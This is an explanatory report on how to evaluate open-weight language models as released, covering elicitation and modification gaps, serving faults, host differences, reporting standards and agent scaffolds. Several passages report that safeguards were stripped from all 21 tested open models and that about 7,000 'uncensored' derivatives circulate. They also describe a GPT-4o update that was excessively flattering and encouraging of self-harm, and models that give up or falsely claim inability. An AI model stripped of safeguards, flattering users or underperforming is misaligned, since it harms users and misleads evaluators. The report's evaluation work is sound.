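# Measuring what open-weight language models can do as released, before anyone modifies them

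## What counts as the model off the shelf

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Well-known examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama family and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers publish test scores alongside such models, and governments, companies and academics run their own tests. Most of these scores describe the model off the shelf, meaning the files as the developer published them, run with ordinary settings and tools. People who download the files can build better tools around the model or train it until it behaves quite differently, and the off-the-shelf score may then be a poor guide to how the result performs.

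### Weights, training and safeguards

A language model is a neural network, a program made up of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. After training, the weights are for practical purposes the model. They form a very large file of numbers that standard software uses to turn text into more text. The Chinese developer Z.ai lists its 2026 model at 753 billion parameters on the release page *GLM-5.3*.

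*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which can continue a text fluently but has not yet been trained to answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training adds these abilities through methods that include fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference is the use of the model after training, when its weights stay fixed. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so the amount of computing used for the same question can vary widely.

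Post-training can account for a large share of what a model does. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4.

A model is only one part of a product. Bengio and colleagues call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. An open-weight release provides the model, and users have to build the rest of the system themselves. The release usually omits the training data and training code, so "open-weight" is more accurate than the popular term "open source".

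That division determines which safeguards remain after a model is released. In a model-level safeguard, the developer trains the weights to refuse harmful requests, so every copy has it. A system-level safeguard is a filter, monitor or account ban that is run by whoever hosts the model and is not part of the weights. Some developers release filters alongside their weights, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, though anyone who runs the model can switch them off. Refusal training takes slightly more effort to remove. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a team from the university and the research group FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could modify every one to get past its built-in protections.

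### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do. A disposition, or propensity, is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. In the standard model of ability, the chance of passing a test item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the item's difficulty, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

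P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. When u is infinite, this reduces to the ability model, so a capability is the special case with no upper limit.

One test item offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model picks the first option and a reckless one picks the third. Both get the item wrong, though both may be able to calculate the expected values.

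Refusals work the same way, as do several habits that METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed in its guidelines for testers: doing half a task and suggesting that someone else finish it, giving up with most of the budget unused, or wrongly insisting that a language model cannot use the internet. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). Tests record performance, so a failed task is evidence of inability only to the extent that the evaluator can rule out an unhelpful disposition or a bad set-up.

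### Three scores and two gaps

The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines capabilities as what something can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". To make those conditions explicit, let M be a set of weights and c a test configuration, meaning everything about a test run apart from the weights and the questions: the prompt, the settings that control randomness, the tools, the limits on time and text, and the number of attempts. S(M, c) is M's average score on a given test under c.

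The off-the-shelf score is D = S(M, c₀), where c₀ stands for the developer's published settings in an ordinary set-up.

The elicited score E(B) is the highest S(M, c) over all configurations that someone with budget B can afford, with the weights unchanged.

The modified score F(B) is the highest S(M′, c) that someone can reach with the same budget if they may also use it to change M's weights, producing M′.

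So long as B is large enough to pay for c₀, the three come in a fixed order:

D ≤ E(B) ≤ F(B)

E(B) is a maximum over configurations that include c₀, so it cannot be lower than D. The options covered by F(B) include leaving the weights unchanged, which costs nothing, so F(B) cannot be lower than E(B). The difference E(B) − D is the elicitation gap, and F(B) − E(B) is the modification gap. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks off the shelf. A team with $5,000 raises that to 55 with better tools and more attempts. Another team with the same budget spends part of it on fine-tuning and reaches 63. If these are the best scores possible for $5,000 without and with changes to the weights, the elicitation gap at that budget is 15 points and the modification gap is 8.

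The condition on B matters because not everyone can meet it. At eight bits per parameter, the weights of GLM-5.3 alone would fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, and Z.ai's default is the highest of three levels of reasoning effort. Someone with a single gaming computer does not have the resources for c₀, and so cannot get the off-the-shelf score.

To measure E or F, an evaluator tries some of the possible configurations or training runs and keeps the best result. One that wasn't tried may have done better, so any measured E or F is a lower bound on the true value. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that the institute did no specific elicitation and expects its set-up to slightly underestimate the models' maximum capability.

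Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, agree that tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, but they add that simulated tampering with the weights gives "tighter upper bounds". A well-executed tampering test can serve as a rough upper bound on what people could get by prompting alone, since F(B) is at least E(B). But it gives only another lower bound on F itself, because the next team may train the model better. To address this problem, METR proposed adding a safety margin to the measured score to cover later improvements, including any by outsiders who had stolen the weights, and ran preliminary experiments to estimate how wide that margin should be.

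A measured maximum can come out too high because scores are noisy. An evaluator who tries fifty configurations on the same questions and reports the top score is partly reporting luck. METR therefore advises evaluators to tune on a development set, choose the best-performing version, and score it on separate test tasks. Picking a different configuration for each question after seeing the results would also inflate the score. METR notes that some fixes help on one kind of task and hurt on another, so c has to be a single configuration for the whole test, though it can include rules for switching tools.

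E and F are meaningful only with a stated budget. With unlimited money, a person could replace M's weights with those of a better model trained from scratch in the same file format, and F would then measure the state of the art instead of M. Unlimited attempts would similarly make E uninformative on any test that a lucky guess can pass. Results also vary between realistic budgets. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploitation tasks, Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 under a two-hour limit and 130 under a six-hour limit, with identical weights. The unit matters too, because two models with the same budget in tokens (words or pieces of words) can have dollar budgets that differ almost fortyfold. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at one of its simulated network attacks at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

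Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. METR was already warning of "elicitation gaps" in its evaluation guide in 2024. It contrasts elicitation with taking a model "exactly as-is", but its minimum programme of elicitation includes some fine-tuning, so the resulting score is an F in the terms used here. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses "capability overhangs" for cases where light fine-tuning or longer reasoning lifts a model well above its advertised results, which combines the two gaps. The "safety gap" of Tse and colleagues is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed, which is one component of F − D, on dangerous tasks only.

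### Borderline cases

The line between E and F is whether a change alters the numbers in the weights file, which makes it modification rather than elicitation. The line between D and E is less clear because it depends on what counts as an ordinary set-up.

A system prompt is text that the operator puts before the user's first message. It doesn't change the weights, so it belongs to c, but it can change behaviour considerably. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses system prompts to move models along a scale from −3 to +3 on traits such as risk aversion. If the developer publishes a recommended system prompt, that prompt is part of c₀. If an evaluator writes one, for instance telling the model that it is taking part in an authorised security exercise, the result counts towards E. Reporting that result as the off-the-shelf score would hide refusals that an ordinary user would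 meet.

A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, returns the results and lets it act over many steps. It also sits outside the weights, but a model cannot attempt an agent task without one, so there is no neutral choice. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for several benchmarks and in a different program for others. Those named scaffolds are as good a c₀ as any available, and a purpose-built scaffold that outperforms them belongs to E. The choice of scaffold determines how much of the score to credit to the weights. Search tools, for example, can supply information the weights lack. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers kept material on biological threats out of a model's training, but the model could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A scaffold could even pass the hard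 parts of a task to a stronger model, which a sensible definition of c rules out or at least requires the evaluator to declare.

Quantisation stores the parameters at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on less hardware. This changes the weights, so a quantised copy counts as modified, and Casper and colleagues list quantisation among the ways of tampering with a model. It fits awkwardly on that list because people mostly quantise to save memory and accept some loss of skill. A low-precision version that the developer itself publishes is a release in its own right, with its own D. If someone else made the version, its score should be labelled accordingly, because a poor result may reflect the compression rather than the original model. Quantised copies matter most at small budgets, where a person who cannot fit the original in memory can only get a score from a compressed copy.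 They are also common. The page for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed 37 quantised derivatives and 3 fine-tuned ones.

A copy that a stranger has altered to refuse less and then uploaded is hard to classify. In everyday speech it is as off-the-shelf as the original, since anyone can download it in the same way. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that had been explicitly tuned to lack safeguards, searchable under words like "uncensored". By the rule above such a copy is a modification, because its weights differ from those the developer released and tested. But the relevant budget is the user's, and the user now only has to download the copy. Tse and colleagues describe a professional team stripping the safeguards once and ordinary users running the result. So F(B) for very small B can jump on the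 day someone uploads a good derivative. Before release no such copies exist, so an evaluator working then has to estimate what will appear. The gain often comes from refusing less, not from new ability. The altered copy should do no better than the original on a test of harmless arithmetic, but it may do far better on a test full of requests that the original declines.

Some developers release the base model alongside the assistant they made from it. Both are published weights, so neither is a modification of the release, and an evaluator who tests only the assistant has tested only half of it. Each model has its own off-the-shelf score under its own c₀. For example, a base model needs worked examples in the prompt where an assistant takes instructions. The base model's D will tend to be poor on anything that needs instruction-following or tools. This does not mean the risk is low, because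 a base model has not been through refusal training, so there is less to remove, and the history of GLM-5.3 shows how far a capable team can move the score from an unchanged base.

### Why a release is permanent

All three scores exist for closed models too, but the developer of a closed model keeps the weights, decides much of the configuration, and can change either later. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

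Some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them through an interface, and customers have used this to override safeguards, but the developer can close the interface. AISI says that with open weights, the options of monitoring users, blocking them and withdrawing the model are "lost permanently". The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) likewise concluded that nobody can feasibly reverse a release. A hosting site can delete the files, which deters casual users, but NTIA notes that people who already have a copy can share it. The developer also cannot be sure that anyone will install a corrected version.

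The provider cannot alter or retire a model once its weights are released, so another laboratory can repeat an off-the-shelf test on exactly the same weights years later. D therefore stays fixed, while the E and F achievable on a given budget rise as scaffolds improve, computing gets cheaper and other people upload derivatives. A developer who measures only D before release has not measured either of the scores that will rise.

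Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights through fine-tuning, rather than the model as released. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, and Z.ai, which is making a concession because it has a commercial interest in open release. They describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access through a hosted interface, and it released the weights last, after the safety evaluations. The company could have stopped at any point before that final step. Few developers test with open release in mind. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They found that one family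 met all four of the evaluation practices they had set as their standard, and most met none.

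## Running the released weights faithfully

Measuring the off-the-shelf score requires running the published weights as their developer intended, which involves about ten separate choices. Most of the wrong choices cause no error message. The model still answers fluently but does worse, and the evaluator blames the weights for a fault in the set-up.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates open-weight models on servers it runs itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai released the model. The staff explain in an appendix how they ran the model, so the assessment is a good example to follow step by step.

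### From the download to a working model

A release on Hugging Face is a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights, and smaller ones hold configuration settings, the rules for cutting text into tokens, and the chat template, which lays out a conversation as text. The developer can replace any of these files later, and the site gives each version of the folder its own code, called a commit. A model's name alone therefore doesn't identify which version an evaluator ran. For example, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, corrected the chat templates of two Kimi K2 releases after publication by editing a settings file, and copies from before and after that edit behave very differently.

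The evaluator also has to pick a numerical precision. The weights of GLM-5.2 take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and half that at 8. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantisation, shifts the model's outputs slightly and occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks. With the 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, the effect on scores is usually too small to notice. On Meta's Llama 3.1 models, FP8 was effectively lossless at every size, well-tuned 8-bit integers lowered accuracy by 1–3%, and 4-bit weights did better than expected. Those figures are averages over many tests, so the loss may be larger on some of them. Moonshot AI, in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, warns that quantisation can degrade long answers in ways that short benchmarks don't reveal.

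CAISI ran the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 rather than the 16-bit one because Z.ai seems to serve FP8 to its users. It inferred this from a listing on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies. The choice makes sense if the aim is to measure what GLM-5.2's users get. An evaluator who wanted to measure the most the released files can do would also run the 16-bit version, at least on a sample of questions.

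The inference engine is the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open engines, and many hosts run private variants. The research organisation Epoch AI lists engine bugs, outdated templates and hardware differences among the reasons why two runs of one model give different results. The way an engineer splits a model across several chips also has a small but measurable effect. Epoch AI also found that hosting companies were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then new, than the established Qwen3. Engineers fix bugs in the serving software over time, so an evaluator who wants to publish soon after a release has to use it when it is least reliable.

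The chat template causes some of the largest errors. It is a short program that turns a conversation into the single stream of text a chat model reads, with markers that show where each turn begins, what tools are available and where the model should start writing. Post-training uses one exact layout. If the engine produces a slightly different one, the model receives a kind of text that was rare or absent in its training.

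vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a bad case. Moonshot AI publishes a test for checking other companies' copies of Kimi K2. As the documentation for EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains, it replays a fixed set of prompts and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. On about 4,000 requests the official service made 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones. An engineer who ran the downloaded model on vLLM got 218.

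The first of the three faults was a missing marker at the end of the prompt. Kimi's template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn only if the engine passes it a certain option. For security reasons, vLLM passes only the options that a template's code lists by name, and Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. vLLM therefore dropped the option, so the prompt ended after the user's message, and the model often continued with plain text when it should have called a tool.

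The second fault occurred when an earlier message in the conversation was empty. vLLM converted the empty message into a more complicated data structure, which the template then printed as raw code in the middle of the prompt. The third fault was in the parser, the code that reads the model's tool calls. The parser required labels such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", which caused vLLM to discard an otherwise usable call.

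After Moonshot and the engineer resolved these problems, the count rose to 1,007, according to the post's results table (the text gives 971). An evaluator who tested Kimi K2 on vLLM before the fix would have concluded that it was hopeless as an agent, even though the same weights were making more than a thousand correct calls elsewhere. The engineer found the first fault by building the prompt text separately and sending it directly to the engine, which fixed most of the failures. Saving the exact text that reaches the model, as well as the conversation the evaluator typed, makes this kind of diagnosis much quicker.

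### Settings for sampling, length and reasoning

With a working model, the evaluator still has to decide how it picks its words. At each step the model gives every possible token a score z. The engine turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, and the temperature T sets how adventurous the draw is:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first has an 88% chance of selection. This rises to 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 73% at 2. The top_p setting removes the tail of unlikely tokens. With top_p at 0.95, the engine takes the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95, and draws only from those. The tail matters more in longer answers. If nonsense tokens hold 0.1% of the probability at every step, 20,000 tokens of reasoning will include about 20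 of them.

When users reported strange benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI traced a significant portion of the cases to wrong sampling settings. Its own service now forces a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering, but it can't do this for downloaded copies. Many evaluators set the temperature to zero to make answers repeatable, which departs from the recommended settings and only partly works. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, notes that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for example because hosts process requests in batches.

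The developer's recommended settings can also vary by test. For *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai used a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On most of its coding and security tests it raised top_p to 1.0, and on one coding test it lowered the temperature to 0.95. An evaluator with a new test has to decide in advance which of these tests it resembles.

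A reasoning model writes its working first, so a cap on output that is too low cuts off the conclusion, and the grader sees a wrong or missing answer. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Moonshot AI allows Kimi K2.6 up to 98,304 tokens on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and Z.ai allowed GLM-5.3 163,840 on Humanity's Last Exam. The engine or host may also cut off any part of a long document that doesn't fit in the context window, which limits how much text the model can take in at once. Engines record why each answer ended, so an evaluator can count how many answers hit the output cap.

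In a multi-step task, the evaluator also has to decide whether to put the model's earlier reasoning back into the prompt. Leaving it out saves space, but a model that relies on it can then no longer follow its plan. The GLM-5.3 template keeps earlier reasoning by default, and Z.ai advises ordinary chat users to turn on a setting that clears it. An evaluator who used that setting in an agent test would be running the model in a way Z.ai did not intend for agents. Moonshot's service checks that the user's software has passed the reasoning back correctly, which suggests that software often fails to.

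Reasoning effort, the last of these settings, controls how long the model thinks. GLM-5.3 accepts low, high and max, and treats any other value as max. An evaluator who asks for "medium", a valid level for some other models, therefore gets max without a warning. The setting can also be lost before it reaches the model. Epoch AI found that one route to gpt-oss-120b, through OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, dropped the effort setting, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Evaluators can check for such errors by comparing the average number of reasoning tokens per answer across levels, which should rise with the level.

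For GLM-5.2, CAISI used Z.ai's recommendations for context length, output cap, temperature, top_p, retained reasoning and system prompt, with thinking at its maximum.

### Checking the set-up against published scores

Few of these faults produce an error, so evaluators need another way to notice them. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, two tests for which Z.ai had published results, and reproduced both results. It says it did this to rule out inference or configuration errors and to confirm that the FP8 version had not lost significant performance. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it served the model in much the same way and used only GPQA-Diamond for the check.

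GPQA-Diamond is a good target because developers' published scores on it seem reliable. Epoch AI found no significant differences between leading models' self-reported results and its own, so an evaluator who falls well short of a published score should suspect the set-up first. AIME complements GPQA-Diamond because its problems need much longer answers. Moonshot AI uses the 2025 edition in its checks because long outputs expose quantisation damage and bugs in the cache where an engine keeps its intermediate results.

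The check could easily miss a loss of two or three points from quantisation, though. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%, but it saw about as much variation when it reran a single implementation unchanged. Averaging many runs would help, as would comparing the FP8 and 16-bit versions question by question.

The check also doesn't cover tool calls. Neither test needs tools, and two of the three Kimi K2 faults arose only around tool calls. A set-up could reproduce the GPQA-Diamond score exactly and still lose half of an agent's actions, which CAISI's cyber and software evaluations depend on. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. That is plausible, but a fault in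 tool handling could produce the same pattern. The ExploitBench results are somewhat reassuring, since CAISI measured 21.4 for GLM-5.2 with its own implementation of the test and Z.ai later published 24.4. A direct check would be better, and for an agent evaluation it should include at least one tool-calling test with a known result.

The International Network also tells evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's and investigate any large discrepancy. It suggests using the exploratory set for this, which it describes elsewhere as a small number of items, such as two to five. A set that small can catch a completely broken model, but not much else. A model that gets 90% of questions right will answer five out of five correctly 59% of the time. If bad serving has cut its accuracy to 70%, it will still get all five right 17% of the time.

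### Does the developer's prompt count as off the shelf?

For its mathematics tests, CAISI added a prompt that Z.ai supplies on the Hugging Face page for GLM-5.2. The prompt is an instruction to respond with an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt.

The effect is large compared with the differences between models. CAISI reports scores for five models on three mathematics benchmarks, and no two models differ by more than 3.7 points on any of them. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6, 95.5 and 97.8 with the prompt, and a 5% loss would have put it last on all three.

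CAISI doesn't explain the difference. The prompt may improve the reasoning, or it may only make the answer easier for the grader to find, in which case some of the lost points were correct answers that the grader missed. Reading the failed transcripts would show which. The distinction matters because only worse reasoning would affect an ordinary user.

Under the definition given earlier, the prompt belongs to the off-the-shelf condition. Anyone can copy it from the page where they download the model, and it contains no mathematics. But people who ask a model for help with algebra don't ask it to rate its confidence, and Z.ai supplies the prompt for use with tests. A developer could also exploit a permissive rule by publishing a long prompt full of hints for a particular benchmark. A reasonable compromise is to accept a published prompt if it covers a whole class of tasks and gives no help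 with their content, and to report scores with and without it. CAISI did nearly that, but it gave the result without the prompt as a range for all the mathematics tests together.

Choosing prompts and settings is harder when comparing models. Epoch AI runs its standard benchmarks with an empty system prompt for every model and each service's default temperature, which is even-handed but may suit some models better than others. The International Network says graders and scoring rules should always be the same for every model, but prompts can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. By that standard, CAISI's use of Z.ai's prompt is legitimate as long as the other models also get prompts that work well for them.

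In 2023 Sclar and colleagues showed that trivial formatting changes, such as in spacing and punctuation, could greatly change the accuracy of models at the time. Epoch AI's results for gpt-oss suggest that reasoning models are much less sensitive to prompts on simple question-and-answer tests. This is fortunate because four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond all word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

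Models can still be sensitive to how a prompt is written, however. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports, from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 closed models, that agents often cope well with technical failures such as timeouts but can still fail when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. The form of the answer can matter too. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) preregistered 45 tests, many of them comparing a request for one probability with a request for five weighted estimates. Eleven effects held up, but ten were smaller than the threshold Jhang had set for a meaningful effect. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose error on one kind of question rose by 10.7 percentage points when it had to give five estimates. Prompt format is now a minor concern for most models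 and tasks, but exceptions such as CAISI's mathematics result are hard to predict.

### Why a hosted model is not the same as its weights

Most people who use an open-weight model, and many evaluators, send requests to a company that hosts it instead of downloading it. The host controls part of the configuration c without disclosing it, may have altered the weights M by quantising them, and can add its own filters. CAISI avoided this by not using any hosted service, including Z.ai's. It warns that tests run through those services may give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

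Hosts can also make a model perform better than its weights would alone. After the fixes to Kimi K2, 318 tool calls on vLLM still failed validation, and the engineer found that the model was sometimes calling tools the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool. The service also corrects irregular labels in the conversation history before passing it to the model. So part of the official service's perfect record comes from code that Moonshot did not release with the weights. When a developer measures its published scores on its own service, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6, someone with only the released files may be unable to reproduce them, even with a careful set-up.

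The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) measured how much hosts differ. It runs the official weights on its own machines, at the developer's recommended precision, and treats the result as 100%. It then tests each host on the same questions, weighting tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents equally. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on the reasoning questions. For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference, and some produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

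Because the index is an average, it can understate a serious fault. A host that matched the reference in two areas but scored 22 on tool calling, against the reference's 37, would get 86% overall, even though its customers' agents would lose about two-fifths of their accuracy with tools.

A later edition of the index, in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, covers 15 hosts. Twelve fell between 92% and 104% of the reference, and the other three scored 90%, 81% and 78%. The order has changed a good deal since the model came out. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reproduced an Artificial Analysis chart of hosts' median scores on AIME 2025. The tests differ, so only the relative positions are comparable:

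| Host of gpt-oss-120b | Median AIME 2025 score, August 2025 | Accuracy index, 2026 (reference = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0% | 104% |
| Google Vertex | 83.3% | 78% |
| Groq | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 81% |
| Microsoft Azure | 93.3% | 97% |

Amazon went from the bottom of the chart to the top, and Together AI moved the other way. Groq and Azure had raised their scores to 93.3% by the time Willison posted this version of the chart. An evaluation that names a host but gives no date is therefore hard to interpret a year later.

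Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond and concluded that the choice of host was the biggest source of variation in results. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, some applied a lower output limit than they advertised, and others refused requests because they were too busy. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. That is fair for rating a host, but Epoch AI's regular benchmarks are meant to rate the model, so it normally clears such errors before publishing a score. The software between the evaluator and the host can also affect scores. MiniMax, a developer cited by Epoch AI, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one that most client programs use.

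These measurements suggest that lower precision does less harm than people often assume. Output limits, tool handling and reduced reasoning explain the largest losses that Artificial Analysis describes. But hosts do use lower precision than developers recommend. Of the 17 hosts that Artificial Analysis lists for GLM-5.2, the cheapest serves a 4-bit version, and the evidence that FP8 is harmless doesn't apply at 4 bits.

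Jhang's November 2026 paper shows what a careful author can claim about results from a hosted model. One experiment sent questions for gpt-oss-120b to the host Groq and switched automatically to Cloudflare when Groq was too busy. The program didn't log which company answered each question, or at what precision. Jhang therefore calls the system tested a "composite API endpoint" and declines to claim that it matches the published checkpoint. Four of the 280 answers stopped mid-calculation. The program didn't record why they ended or how many tokens they used, so nobody can tell whether a length limit cut them off. In the main experiment, Jhang ran a small Qwen model locally and could name the exact file format and precision.

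Hosted testing is still the right method for some questions, such as how well a host runs the model for a business that plans to buy access from it. Many academics also can't afford to run the model themselves. Moonshot's full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight specialised chips each, before any evaluation begins. Evaluators who can't self-host can at least choose a host whose results match a self-run reference, and report their result as a score for that host on that date.

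### What evaluators should record

In January 2026, NIST's CAISI released draft general guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by 31 March. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and fall into three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

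Under the draft, evaluators should document their protocol settings, including the number of attempts per question, and track results as they go. They should consider reporting results for individual questions as well as averages. The draft treats publishing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, adds that evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors, avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers, and pay particular attention to whether the model had internet access, since it could look up the answers. The draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers think this is too lax and want several runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run cannot show whether a model always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably.

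The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on the NIST draft and deals more directly with the problems of open weights. It warns that different hosts may serve the same model with "materially different capabilities", and asks evaluators to record the host and whatever they know about its set-up. They should also keep complete logs that include the model and test-code versions, the prompt templates and the inference settings. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks for the system and user prompts and any conflicts of interest. Epoch AI's comparison of hosts, for example, discloses that OpenRouter paid for the experiments run on its platform.

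CAISI's account of GLM-5.2 does well on many of these points. It gives the precision and the reason for it, the types of chip, the wording of the mathematics prompt and the tests used for the reproduction check. It doesn't name the inference engine or the commit, and it refers to Z.ai's recommended settings without giving their values. Nor does it print Z.ai's two scores beside its own. Another laboratory could come close to repeating the work but would have to guess at those details. To remove the guesswork, a report on an open-weight model has to state:

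- the exact files, by repository and commit, and whether they are the base model or the assistant
- the numerical precision, and who produced the quantised version if there is one
- the inference engine and its version, the hardware, and how the model was split across chips
- the chat template and tool-call parser, with any changes the evaluator made
- the temperature, top_p and any other sampling settings, as numbers
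- the context window and output cap, and the share of answers that hit the cap
- whether earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt, the effort level, and the average number of reasoning tokens per answer
- every prompt in full, who wrote it, and the score without it if the developer supplied it
- the scaffold, tools and token budget, and which safeguards were active
- for a hosted model, the host, the dates, any automatic switching between hosts, and how failed requests counted
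- the published scores chosen for the reproduction check, the evaluator's own scores on the same tests, and the number of runs behind each
- the number of questions and attempts, the grading method, and the uncertainty of each result
- who paid for the work, and any ties to the developer or host

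## Agent tools, token budgets and repeated attempts

On GPQA-Diamond and AIME, the model gives one answer per question. Other tests involve tasks that can take hundreds of actions, such as repairing a program or moving through a simulated network. The scaffold carries out those actions, so the score depends partly on how the scaffold works and when it stops.

### How an agent test runs

The scaffold first sends the model the task and a list of tools it can call. The model replies with reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This loop repeats until the model finishes, gives up or reaches a limit. For most of its agent tests, CAISI uses a standard version of the loop called ReAct, which comes with AISI's open-source testing software,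 Inspect.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known, already patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, a model can earn up to 16 flags, arranged in five tiers that run from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. The model has six tools: one gives the instructions, one runs commands, three handle files, and one grades an attempt. It can request a grade any number of times, and it keeps any flag it earns for the rest of the run.

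In early experiments some models stopped well before the limit, so Lee and Brumley added optional coaching. The scaffold sends a reminder after 50 turns without a grade, an instruction to consolidate when the model has used 75% of its turns, and a prompt to continue if it stops early. With coaching, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier on 22 flaws instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because about three times as many of its runs ended in connection failures. Among the open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 rose from 0 to 3 and GLM-5.1 stayed at 3.

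Gemini therefore scores higher than GPT-5.5 on this measure without coaching and much lower with it, although neither model's weights changed. An agent's off-the-shelf score always measures the combination of model, scaffold and budget.

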